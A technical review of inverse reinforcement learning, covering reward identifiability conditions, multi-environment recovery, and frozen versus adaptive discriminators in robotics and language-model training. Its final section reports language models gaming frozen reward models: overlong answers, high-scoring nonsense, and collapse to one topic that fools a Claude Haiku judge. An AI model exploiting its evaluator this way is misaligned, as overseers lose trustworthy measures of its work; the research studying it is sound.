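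*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a reward can transfer when the expert's demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. Its method chooses which dynamics to collect demonstrations under. In the crossed experiment, however, all the demonstrations for a given reward came from a single environment, whichever optimizer was used.

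## When one environment cannot reveal the reward

A method could learn the wrong reward even if it had unlimited demonstrations and found a reward that explained the expert's policy exactly, because experts with different goals behave identically in some environments. This problem is separate from forgetting, memorised demonstrations and badly chosen optimizers, which are all failures of learning.

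In 2017, Fu and colleagues gave a condition on the dynamics under which a state-only reward was supposed to be recoverable from one environment. Their theorem holds when each action has only one possible result, but it can fail when results are random, as it does in one small example. A replacement condition published in 2024 fails on the same example.

### The decomposability theorem

The theorem assumes that the ground-truth reward r and the learned reward r' both depend only on the state, and that r' gives the same optimal policy as r in the source environment. It also assumes that the dynamics are "decomposable", meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, r' equals r plus a constant, so r' is disentangled under all dynamics.

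The proof uses maximum-entropy policies. Two state-only rewards give the same policy only if they differ by shaping, averaged over the next states:

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so the equation must hold for every action available in s. Suppose the left door of a hallway always leads to the kitchen and the right door always leads to the bedroom. The equation for the left door contains γΦ(kitchen) and the one for the right door contains γΦ(bedroom). The equations are otherwise identical, so Φ(kitchen) must equal Φ(bedroom). If all states are linked, repeating this step shows that Φ is the same everywhere, so r' differs from r only by a constant. For deterministic dynamics, Fu and colleagues also prove that, when an AIRL discriminator is at its optimum, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant.

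Without the links, the learned reward can be wrong even in an environment with no randomness. For example, a robot on a chessboard might have to move to a neighbouring square at every step. If black squares lead only to white ones and white only to black, no black square is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white square does not change which behaviour is best, because the 0.9 gained on a black square is cancelled by the 1 lost on the next move, which is discounted to 0.9. But if the robot is later allowed to stand still, the altered reward gives it a reason to stay on a black square. Letting it stand still in the source environment would have prevented this by linking each square to its neighbours.

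### Two states and a coin toss

Suppose an agent is in state X or state Y and has two actions, each of which leads to X or Y with equal probability. One expert receives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and another receives the opposite. Neither can affect where it goes, so under maximum-entropy training both take each action half the time, and we can't tell them apart however many demonstrations we have.

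In the target environment, the first action always leads to X and the second always leads to Y. With γ = 0.9, maximum-entropy training gives:

| Reward in X / Y | Source: takes first action | Target: takes first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 50% | 71% |
| 0 / 1 | 50% | 29% |

Without the entropy bonus, the agent in the target environment would always go to X under the first reward and always to Y under the second.

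Both states can follow X, so they are linked and the source dynamics are decomposable. The proof fails at the claim that all states that can follow s must have the same Φ. When the next state is random, the equation constrains only the average of Φ for each action. If Φ is 1 in X and −1 in Y, that average is 0 for both actions, and the shaping turns the first expert's reward into the second's.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version. In it, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. The best maximum-entropy policy is to act at random, as it would be if all states had the same reward.

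In the coin-toss example, a perfectly trained AIRL discriminator would recover neither expert's reward. The expert and the learner toss the same coin, so the next state gives no information about which of them acted. The best f is therefore log 0.5 on every transition, so h must be constant and g must be equal in X and Y. A new policy trained on this g in the target environment would not favor either state.

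### The rank condition

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces decomposability with a condition on a matrix P. Each entry of P is the probability of moving from one state to another under the optimal policy, averaged over the actions that the policy might take. The condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix and the rank counts the independent rows. Zhang and colleagues call the condition both necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant.

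In the coin-toss example, every entry of P is 0.5. The rows of P − I are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). One is the negative of the other, so the rank is 1. This equals the required |S| − 1, but the reward can't be recovered.

Both papers start from the correct equation, which must hold for each action separately. They then average it over the policy's actions, leaving one equation per state. The difference between the equations for two actions rules out a wrong Φ, as with the two doors in the hallway, but averaging discards that difference. Any Φ can satisfy the averaged equation, because r' can change to match it. The papers get a constant Φ by solving the equation with r' − r set to zero, which assumes most of what they need to prove.

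The condition isn't necessary either. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states. The agent can never leave the first or the third, and goes from the middle state to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward. That is right if chance decides where the agent goes. But suppose the expert has three actions in the middle state, each leading to a different state with certainty, and takes each a third of the time. Then its behaviour shows that it values the three states equally, which is enough to recover the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

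Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues ask how likely the condition is to hold for a random P. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. The rank of P − I is the number of its nonzero singular values. One singular value is exactly zero, and the rest approach 1 as the number of states grows. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result. The pattern largely holds when they set some transitions to zero to represent walls, although wide walls move some singular values away from 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the environment is not the cause of AIRL's poor transfer.

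The random-matrix result doesn't support this conclusion, because it concerns a matrix that no longer contains the relevant information. The rank condition is also very easy to meet. A standard result on Markov chains implies that it holds whenever the agent can end up permanently in only one region, which is always the case if every state can be reached from every other.

They may still be right that the environment isn't the problem in the maze and ant experiments. The simulated physics is essentially deterministic, and an agent can stay roughly where it is, so linking is probably enough to recover a state-only reward in principle. If so, the failures come from learning.

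### What the actions have to reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already given a correct condition. Suppose each state is assigned a number, and for each action we average the next state's number over the possible next states. If, within each state, every available action gives the same average, the numbers can serve as a Φ that we cannot detect from the expert's behaviour. A state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the only assignments that pass this test give every state the same number.

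The coin-toss example fails because assigning 1 to X and −1 to Y passes the test. Cao and colleagues point out a simpler failure, in which the agent has only one action. It then makes no choices to learn from, even though all the states may be linked. They consider the 2017 condition imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient.

They also show that linking is enough for deterministic dynamics, and for random dynamics if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. This result doesn't cover Fu and colleagues' small random environments, which had 16 states and only 4 actions. But the general condition almost certainly holds there if they drew the transitions for each action separately. That agrees with their finding that state-only AIRL recovered the true reward.

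An environment can meet the condition and still reveal very little about the reward. Suppose the coin is slightly biased, so that the first action leads to X 51% of the time and the second 49%. The reward is now recoverable in theory, but the expert who prefers X takes the first action only 50.45% of the time. Distinguishing this from indifference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 50,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that errors in the estimated policy and dynamics can make the recovered reward unreliable if the equations are only just solvable.

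AIRL also has its own problem with random dynamics. In its state-only version, f depends on the action only through the next state. If an action meant to reach X leads to Y by bad luck, f is the same as if the agent had gone to Y on purpose. An ideal discriminator would distinguish these cases whenever the expert prefers one of the two actions. The network can only fit a compromise between them, and the proof that g equals the true reward doesn't cover that compromise. AIRL may therefore fail to recover the true reward even when it can be recovered from the demonstrations.

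### When the expert cares about actions

If the reward can depend on the action, one environment is normally not enough. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 rewards to find. The expert's policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 48 in total, which leaves 16 unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to one free number v(s) for each state. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, every reward of the form

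r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

explains the expert's policy π perfectly, whatever v is.

Restricting the reward to states removes this freedom, but can give a wrong answer. In the earlier lever-and-door example, one expert cares only about the left lever, but a state-only reward can perfectly explain its behaviour as a preference for room A. Such mistakes can often be detected, because a state-only reward usually can't exactly explain a policy based on action preferences. Cao and colleagues give equations for checking this, and suggest a least-squares solution when there is no exact fit. A good fit doesn't prove that the expert cared only about states, though a poor one is a useful warning that it may not have.

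Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must be state-only to work under all dynamics. Their proof assumes that the true reward is state-only, so it doesn't justify using state-only rewards for every task. For the expert who cares about the lever, the true reward depends on the action and still works under all dynamics.

Adding a deadline can provide the missing information without changing the environment. If the episode ended as soon as the lever moved, the expert who wanted room A would have no reason to prefer either lever, while the other would still pull left 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues study deterministic environments with a fixed time limit in which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. They prove that, if the limit is long enough, even a reward that depends on actions can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning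 that the lengths of its possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1. The chessboard with forced moves fails this test because all its loops have even length. Letting the agent stay put in just one state would make it aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist studying the goals of mice to build a maze in which a mouse can sit still.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics with enough different actions. The observer has to see how the policy changes as the deadline approaches, and must know any reward given at the end. AIRL's g and h don't take time as an input, so AIRL can't make full use of a deadline unless the state includes a clock.

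### Watching the expert in a second environment

Changing the dynamics is a more general solution. If someone swapped the doors and asked for new demonstrations, the two lever experts would then behave differently.

Suppose the expert's reward in the two coin-toss environments may depend on both the state and the action. Under the coin toss, an action has no effect on the future, so the expert's choices show only how much it likes each action for its own sake. In the other environment, its choices also reflect how much it values the state that each action leads to. Comparing its choices in the two environments gives the value of the states, and then the whole reward up to a constant. The coin toss is therefore useful here, even though it revealed nothing about a state-only reward.

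Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a computable test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two coin-toss environments, the rank is 3, as required. Unlike the condition on P, this test keeps each action separate.

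The environments don't have to be very different. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered an action-dependent reward from two experts. One expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time, and the other's did so 20% of the time. Two sets of random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions also passed the test in all 100 trials. These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also change a matrix's rank, so the paper gives a stricter version of the test for estimated dynamics.

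Two experts in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward if one discounts the future more heavily than the other, but only where a single expert would have been enough to recover a state-only reward. In the coin-toss example, a second expert with a different discount factor does not help.

Some rewards can't be identified, no matter how many environments the expert acts in. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes by itself. An expert who enjoys sunshine can't get more of it, so this preference never affects the expert's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward when the state contains such a variable, even if the variable follows different rules in each environment.

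The missing part of the reward may not matter for transfer. A reward for sunshine, for example, would become a problem only if the agent could control the weather in the target environment. They show that rewards learned from two environments are certain to work in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a windy grid, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train optimal policies under other patterns, although the full reward was still unknown. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the stacked matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but experts facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict the best decisions when the size was 0.6.

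*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how much return a wrong reward would lose, which passing or failing such a test doesn't show. According to Villin and colleagues' summary of the result, a reward learned in one environment transfers only if the features of the reward that matter in the target environment overlap enough with those that the source environment reveals.

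The direction of transfer can also matter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching an agent in the first grid gives a reward that works in both. Even with unlimited feedback, teaching it only in the second leaves several possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

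### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing the environments. It first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the best policy under each set would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and selects the set with the strongest response for the next demonstration. In the biased-coin example, it would favour a set of dynamics in which the actions had a large effect on the next state.

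After n rounds, the worst loss of return across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many sets of dynamics there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the method collects. The guarantees also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert is, and neither assumption holds when a neural network learns a reward from joint angles.

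When nobody can change the dynamics, identifying the reward requires additional assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a reward that is either sparse (zero almost everywhere) or low-rank as a matrix. These assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, but sparsity wouldn't identify the reward in the lever example, because a reward for the left lever and a reward for room A each have a single nonzero entry.

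Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine demonstrations from many agents that share an environment but have different rewards. They assume that all the rewards are built from a few common components, so one agent's behaviour can provide information about states that another never visits. In their experiments, the learned rewards transferred to new environments with less loss than the baselines' rewards. Combining demonstrations helps when they cover too few states. Under the coin toss, however, agents who cared only about which state they were in would all behave alike, so adding more of them would reveal nothing about their rewards.

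## Rewards trained to be reusable

GAIL's and AIRL's discriminators are trained to tell the expert from the learner, which becomes impossible once the learner imitates well. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) instead trained a discriminator to tell successful attempts from failed ones. They wanted to learn a reward while a robot arm practised on one set of objects, then use that reward to train new policies on other objects.

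### Success and failure as labels

In DrS (dense reward learning from stages), the environment signals whether each attempt succeeded. The method stores every attempt, using successful ones and any expert demonstrations as positive examples and failed ones as negative examples.

Suppose the gripper is directly above the object in 3% of the steps of successful attempts and 1% of the steps of failed ones. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of steps from each, its ideal output for that state is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. When the policy later succeeds every time, the discriminator is still trained on the stored failures, so the output stays at 0.75. By then, GAIL's output would be 0.5, or moving towards it if GAIL also had a replay buffer.

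The policy still has some influence on the DrS reward. The negative examples include a skilled policy's rare failures, which look like successes until something goes wrong. Mu, Liu and Su stop training a discriminator once the success rate is high enough, partly because they found this made the reward more robust.

For long tasks, they also split the work into stages. In the pick-and-place task, the robot has to grasp an object, bring it close to a goal position and then hold everything still. A simple check reports when the robot completes each stage, and each stage has its own discriminator. The positive examples for stage k are attempts that got beyond it, and the negative examples are attempts that did not. The reward is

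R(s') = k + α tanh(d_k(s')),

where k is the current stage, counting from 0, d_k is the output of that stage's discriminator and α is 1/3. The tanh function keeps the second term between −1/3 and 1/3. A step in stage 0 therefore earns at most 1/3, while a step in stage 1 earns at least 2/3, so the robot can't do better by lingering in an earlier stage.

Mu, Liu and Su tested the frozen rewards on simulated tasks with new objects. They learned a pick-and-place reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. For turning faucets, they learned the reward on 10 faucets and reused it on 50 others. For opening cabinet doors, they learned it on 4 cabinets and reused it on 6 others. In all three tasks, new policies learned better from the DrS reward than from the stage number k alone. In pick-and-place and faucet turning, the new policies did about as well as policies trained on rewards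 that experts had written by hand.

Two other learned rewards, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, produced no successes, but they are weak comparisons. VICE-RAQ had already failed on the training objects. ORIL learned its reward from fixed recordings without practice in the environment, so nothing corrected its mistakes.

### Better labels or more supervision?

A separate experiment on pick-and-place helps explain why DrS works. Mu, Liu and Su compared the full method with two reduced versions. One kept the success and failure labels but treated the whole task as a single stage. The other used GAIL's ordinary discriminator and added the stage number to its reward when training the new policy. All three reached similar success rates on the training objects, but only the full method's reward could train a policy on new objects.

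The single-stage result is more surprising, because the reward failed even though its negative examples never turn into positives, which avoids the one-half problem. A signal that lasts until the end of training is evidently not enough to make a reward reusable. The signal may have been too weak early in an attempt, since a robot reaching for an object looks much the same whether or not it later drops it. The two-stage reward did work on new objects, though policies learned from it more slowly than from the three-stage reward.

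Stage labels weren't enough either, because the GAIL version had them and failed. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because DrS had a discriminator for each stage, whereas GAIL had one for the whole task. Mu, Liu and Su also didn't report retraining on the original objects, so GAIL's reward may have failed because the objects were new or because it couldn't train a new policy on any object.

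DrS requires someone to supply the success signal and the stage checks. Reusing the reward also requires the stage checks, because k is part of the formula, but the finished policy can run without them. Supplying the signal and the checks is still much less work than writing a reward by hand. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took its designers over a month and has more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable numbers, while the stage checks take seven lines.

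However, the success signal in DrS already defines the goal, and the demonstrations are optional. The method is good evidence that a discriminator can produce a reusable reward, but not that one can work out an expert's goal from demonstrations.

### Training the reward through the policy

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns a reward from demonstrations alone, using two nested loops. The inner loop updates the policy to earn more under the current reward. The outer loop compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. It then calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy's update, and adjusts the reward in the direction that would have brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's.

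Suppose a robot on a line makes one move from position 0, and the expert always moves to position 1. The reward is −(s − c)², which is highest at position c, so the method has to learn c. The robot currently moves to position m. Each inner step moves m halfway to c, and each outer step then adds 1 − m to c. Both m and c start at 0.

| Round | m after the inner step | c after the outer step |
|---|---|---|
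| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 |

In round 3 the robot imitates the expert perfectly, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward would go to 1.5. The next inner step moves the robot past 1, which shows that the reward is wrong. The two numbers settle only when both equal 1. The imitation error is then zero and the reward stops changing, so it keeps its shape, as f-IRL's reward does.

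This method doesn't work with every optimizer, because the outer loop has to calculate how the reward affects the policy's update. Szot and colleagues used PPO and ruled out SAC, which uses the reward to train value estimates rather than to update the policy directly.

### New starts and goals

Szot and colleagues argue that maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL and f-IRL, learn rewards that only mark out the demonstrated path. They illustrate this with a task in which a point has to reach the centre of a square in five steps, given one demonstration from each corner. AIRL's state-only g was high along the four diagonal paths and low everywhere else. BC-IRL's reward rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction.

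They then trained new policies on each frozen reward, from both the original starting positions and new, non-overlapping ones. The table gives the mean squared final distance from the goal over three runs. Guided cost learning is an older maximum-entropy method that relies on sampled trajectories. The exact version divides the square into cells instead of sampling.

| Method | Original policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
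|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Maximum entropy, exact | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

AIRL's reward passed the retraining test here. Guided cost learning imitated best but learned the worst reward, which is another reason not to choose a reward by its imitation score.

AIRL's average distance of 0.53 probably comes from two good runs and one bad one. The paper gives its standard error as 0.78, but three distances that average 0.53 can't have a standard error above 0.53, so 0.78 is presumably the standard deviation. Two runs at 0.08 and one at 1.43 would give the reported mean and spread.

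AIRL also did much better when the new policy trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, getting to within 0.08 of the goal from the new starts. The reward therefore peaked in roughly the right place but did little to guide the policy there.

Part of this weakness may come from freezing only g. AIRL's shaping term is supposed to absorb the kind of step-by-step guidance that BC-IRL's reward provides, but Szot and colleagues discarded that term. Discarding it makes sense when the dynamics change, but here only the starting positions changed. Freezing f, which includes the shaping term, would have been a fairer comparison, though that term might have been just as unreliable away from the demonstrations.

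BC-IRL did much worse when Szot and colleagues added an obstacle. Its original policy ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on its reward ended 0.62 from the goal when they began at the same starting points and 0.79 when they began at new ones. New policies trained on AIRL's reward ended 1.42 from the goal in both cases. Policies trained on the exact maximum-entropy reward ended 0.83 from the goal when they began at the new starting points, almost the same as BC-IRL's. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than BC-IRL's reward.

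### Reaching further with a robot arm

Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach target positions inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, using 100 demonstrations. They then moved the targets to larger cubes. In some tests the targets could be anywhere in the larger cube, and in others only in the parts that training had not covered. The table gives success rates.

| Targets | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | AIRL policy, unchanged | GAIL policy, unchanged |
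|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 m cube | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 m cube | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 m, new parts only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 m, new parts only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 m, new parts only | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the 0.4-metre cube, which has eight times the volume of the original, policies trained with AIRL's reward succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 57% for AIRL's old policy. This is good evidence that an AIRL reward can be worth keeping. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward lost its advantage over the old policy, while BC-IRL's reward still worked most of the time.

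The gap between BC-IRL and AIRL in the largest cube depended on the number of demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations instead of 100, BC-IRL's success rate was 56% and AIRL's was 48%, a difference that could be chance given the large spread between runs. With five demonstrations, BC-IRL's success rate was 69% and AIRL's was 42%.

Szot and colleagues also continued training the old policies on the frozen rewards. In the new parts of the 0.25-metre cube, this cut the AIRL policy's success rate from 74% to 5%, although a policy trained from scratch on AIRL's reward reached 98%. They don't explain the difference, but it weakens the failed ant transfer in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as evidence against the reward, because that experiment also continued training an old policy.

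BC-IRL and AIRL used the same demonstrations, the same optimizer and state-only rewards, and neither had a success signal. BC-IRL's advantage therefore can't come from extra supervision, and the most likely cause is its different training objective. Both methods also use the states that the learner visits while exploring. AIRL treats those states as examples of what the expert doesn't do, whereas BC-IRL adjusts their rewards so that training on them makes the policy act more like the expert.

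That objective favours rewards that help a policy learn quickly, so BC-IRL's reward may contain shaping that depends on the source dynamics. Szot and colleagues did not test BC-IRL under changed dynamics. They also never trained a new policy on GAIL's reward, because they considered it too closely tied to the policy it was learned alongside.

### Fixed rewards without a discriminator

Another way to keep a reward from depending on the learner is to learn it before training the policy. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) did this by adding random noise to expert data and training a network to estimate how closely a sample resembles the original data. The network's output then provides a fixed reward for policy training. The noisy samples play a similar role to a discriminator's negative examples, but they don't become more like the expert's data as the learner improves.

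Diwan and colleagues used the same idea in NEAR, their alternative to adversarial motion priors. They learned rewards for several noise levels in advance, because a reward learned with a lot of noise can guide a clumsy policy, and one learned with little noise can correct small errors. But NEAR switches between these rewards as the policy improves, so the reward still changes during training, and the policy's return often dropped after a switch. NEAR imitated about as well as adversarial motion priors overall, but did worse when trained on only one recorded clip.

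In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the score-matching motion priors that *ExpertGen* later described. They trained a diffusion model on short clips of human motion, froze it, and used it to reward a simulated humanoid. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the model's average error at three fixed noise levels.

They also tested the adversarial alternative by retraining. They trained a policy and a discriminator together with adversarial motion priors, froze the discriminator, and trained new policies on it, without a task reward, to imitate the same clip. The table gives the average position error in metres over three runs.

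| Motion | Adversarial, discriminator still learning | Adversarial, discriminator frozen | Frozen diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.088 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| Spin kick | 0.049 | 0.324 | 0.059 |
| Cartwheel | 0.043 | 0.419 | 0.043 |
| Backflip | 0.058 | 0.272 | 0.069 |
| Crawl | 0.011 | 0.285 | 0.011 |

The first two columns show results for the same kind of discriminator on the same motions, and differ mainly in whether it kept learning. Freezing the discriminator raised the error by about half for walking and running, and to roughly 5 to 26 times its original size for the other motions. This is some of the strongest evidence that an adversarial reward can depend on continual correction, although Mu, Zhang and colleagues didn't try averaging several saved discriminators.

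In another test, the humanoid had to reach a target while moving in a particular style, such as holding its arms out like an aeroplane's wings. With a frozen discriminator, the policies earned 77% of the maximum task reward on average, but a separate classifier recognised the right style only 21% of the time. As the new policy trained, the discriminator became less accurate, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

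A frozen discriminator could also be worse than no learned reward. In a steering task, policies trained on the task reward alone scored 0.90 out of 1. Adding a frozen discriminator lowered the score to 0.24, while adding the frozen diffusion model gave 0.91. The same diffusion model also worked for reaching targets and dodging balls.

Success labels do not explain why the diffusion model worked, since the clip-imitation tests had none. The noisy examples may explain it, but the network and its training objective also changed. Freezing a discriminator trained to tell expert motions from noisy copies would help separate these causes.

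Mu, Zhang and colleagues divide the error at each noise level by its running average. Without this step, the backflip error was 0.279, about the same as with a frozen discriminator. The running average appears to come from the learner's own movements. If so, the same movement could earn a different reward later in training, even though the model is fixed.

Two papers from August 2026 also build on frozen rewards. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* keeps the diffusion model frozen and adds a small trainable part that adjusts it to the situation. *PFM-HR* learns from individual poses instead of motion clips and uses the frozen result as an additional reward when a humanoid robot has to follow a recorded motion.

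These rewards are designed to measure resemblance to the recorded motion, a property that Szot and colleagues criticised in AIRL's reward. Moderate changes in dynamics needn't be a problem. Mu, Zhang and colleagues varied mass and friction during training, and the resulting walking policy worked on a real robot. But the ant with two disabled legs had to abandon the expert's gait, and a reward for resembling that gait would probably hinder it.

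## Frozen discriminators as rewards for language models

Some language model developers now use the same adversarial loop as roboticists. The state is a prompt, the action is the model's answer, and the demonstrations are answers written by people or a stronger model. The discriminator is usually another language model, adapted to output a score.

Reusing a reward is in some ways easier with language models than with robots. There is no body to change, so a reward can't fail because of new dynamics. A new policy also normally starts from a model that already writes fluently, so a frozen reward doesn't have to guide it from incompetence to basic skill, as it might with a robot. But the reward still has to stay reliable while a policy is optimised against it, and there are vastly more possible answers than any discriminator can be trained on.

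Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, looked directly for nonsense that the discriminator scored highly. They used GAIL to train a small recurrent network on film dialogue, with replies of at most five tokens (words or punctuation marks). They then gave the discriminator random five-token sequences. Most scored badly, but a few meaningless ones got high rewards.

The policy's own best-scoring replies weren't much better. One of them answered "i was just wondering" with "ok what ? she good ?". The lowest-scoring replies included some made up only of question marks, so the discriminator had apparently learned to score replies higher when they mixed words and punctuation.

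Kasmanoff and Zalkikar didn't train a new policy on this reward, but their vocabulary of 1,929 tokens allows about 27 quadrillion five-token replies. If only one in a billion were high-scoring nonsense, there would still be 27 million for a new policy to find.

### Why ranking is safer than training

Whether such replies matter depends on how someone uses the frozen score. In ranking, a model writes several replies and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Ranking doesn't change the model, so if it writes a certain bad reply once in a million attempts, a user who picks from 16 replies will keep that one at most 16 times in a million, however high its score.

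Training has no such limit. As in the earlier drawer example, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, but here the reward is first divided by β, the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) sets β to 0.001. If the one-in-a-million answer scores 0.02 higher than all the others on a scale from 0 to 1, its odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The ideal policy then gives that answer more than 99% of the time. Real training moves toward this policy but stops well short of it.

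### Training on a fixed discriminator

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a fixed discriminator with one that kept learning. They wanted small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its answers, without access to its token probabilities. For the fixed version, they trained a student to copy the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They froze this student and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and used its score to train the student.

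After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation.

That last claim is a little overstated. On the same test set, the average answer from their 14-billion-parameter student grew from 322 tokens before training to 439 after, a third longer than the teacher's. They also chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether the answers were an acceptable length. Updating the discriminator evidently controlled length much better, but didn't stop it from growing.

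In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) found the same problem with a much simpler discriminator. It uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model. When they froze the discriminator and trained a policy on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they kept refitting it to recent answers, the average grew only from 553 to 648. A separate judge model rated the answers from the policy trained with refitting better in 84.2% of comparisons, not counting ties.

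By the end, the frozen discriminator almost always scored the policy's answers above the expert answers. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random expert answer above a random answer from the policy, had fallen to 0.094 for one of the two audiences and 0.057 for the other. Random guessing would give 0.5. Limiting the reward to a few named features makes this kind of failure easier to diagnose, but doesn't prevent it.

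In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme collapse with a frozen judge that had never been a discriminator. They trained a model to write abstracts of research papers and rewarded it whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its abstract for a real one. They gave Haiku a real abstract for comparison and instructions that described the real papers as medical and biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

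A judge that started from the open model Qwen3-14B and was trained alongside the writer led to varied abstracts, nearly all of them biomedical. It also differed from the frozen judge in size, instructions and form of reward, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

All three results count against training a policy on a fixed score. They leave open whether a discriminator is worth keeping after adversarial training, because none of the frozen models had gone through that training. Ye and colleagues' discriminator was trained on answers from only one student, and Wiliński and colleagues froze theirs after its initial fit. A discriminator from the end of a full run would have been trained against many more attempts to fool it, though it might also have forgotten the early ones. None of the language-model papers discussed here reports training a new policy on such a discriminator.

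Continuing to train the discriminator doesn't fully solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the policy and evaluator can jointly converge on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

### Ranking with a fixed discriminator

Wiliński and colleagues also tried ranking, with modest success. They fitted discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, and used them to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. The judge model chose the selected answer over a random alternative in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 62.7% for answers meant for children and 54.1% for those meant for adults, though the result for adults could be chance.

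These discriminators were good at telling GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B, with AUCs of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, but that is a different task from telling a good GPT-OSS-20B answer from a mediocre one. Wiliński and colleagues also noticed that the 16 candidates were often very similar, which left little to choose between.

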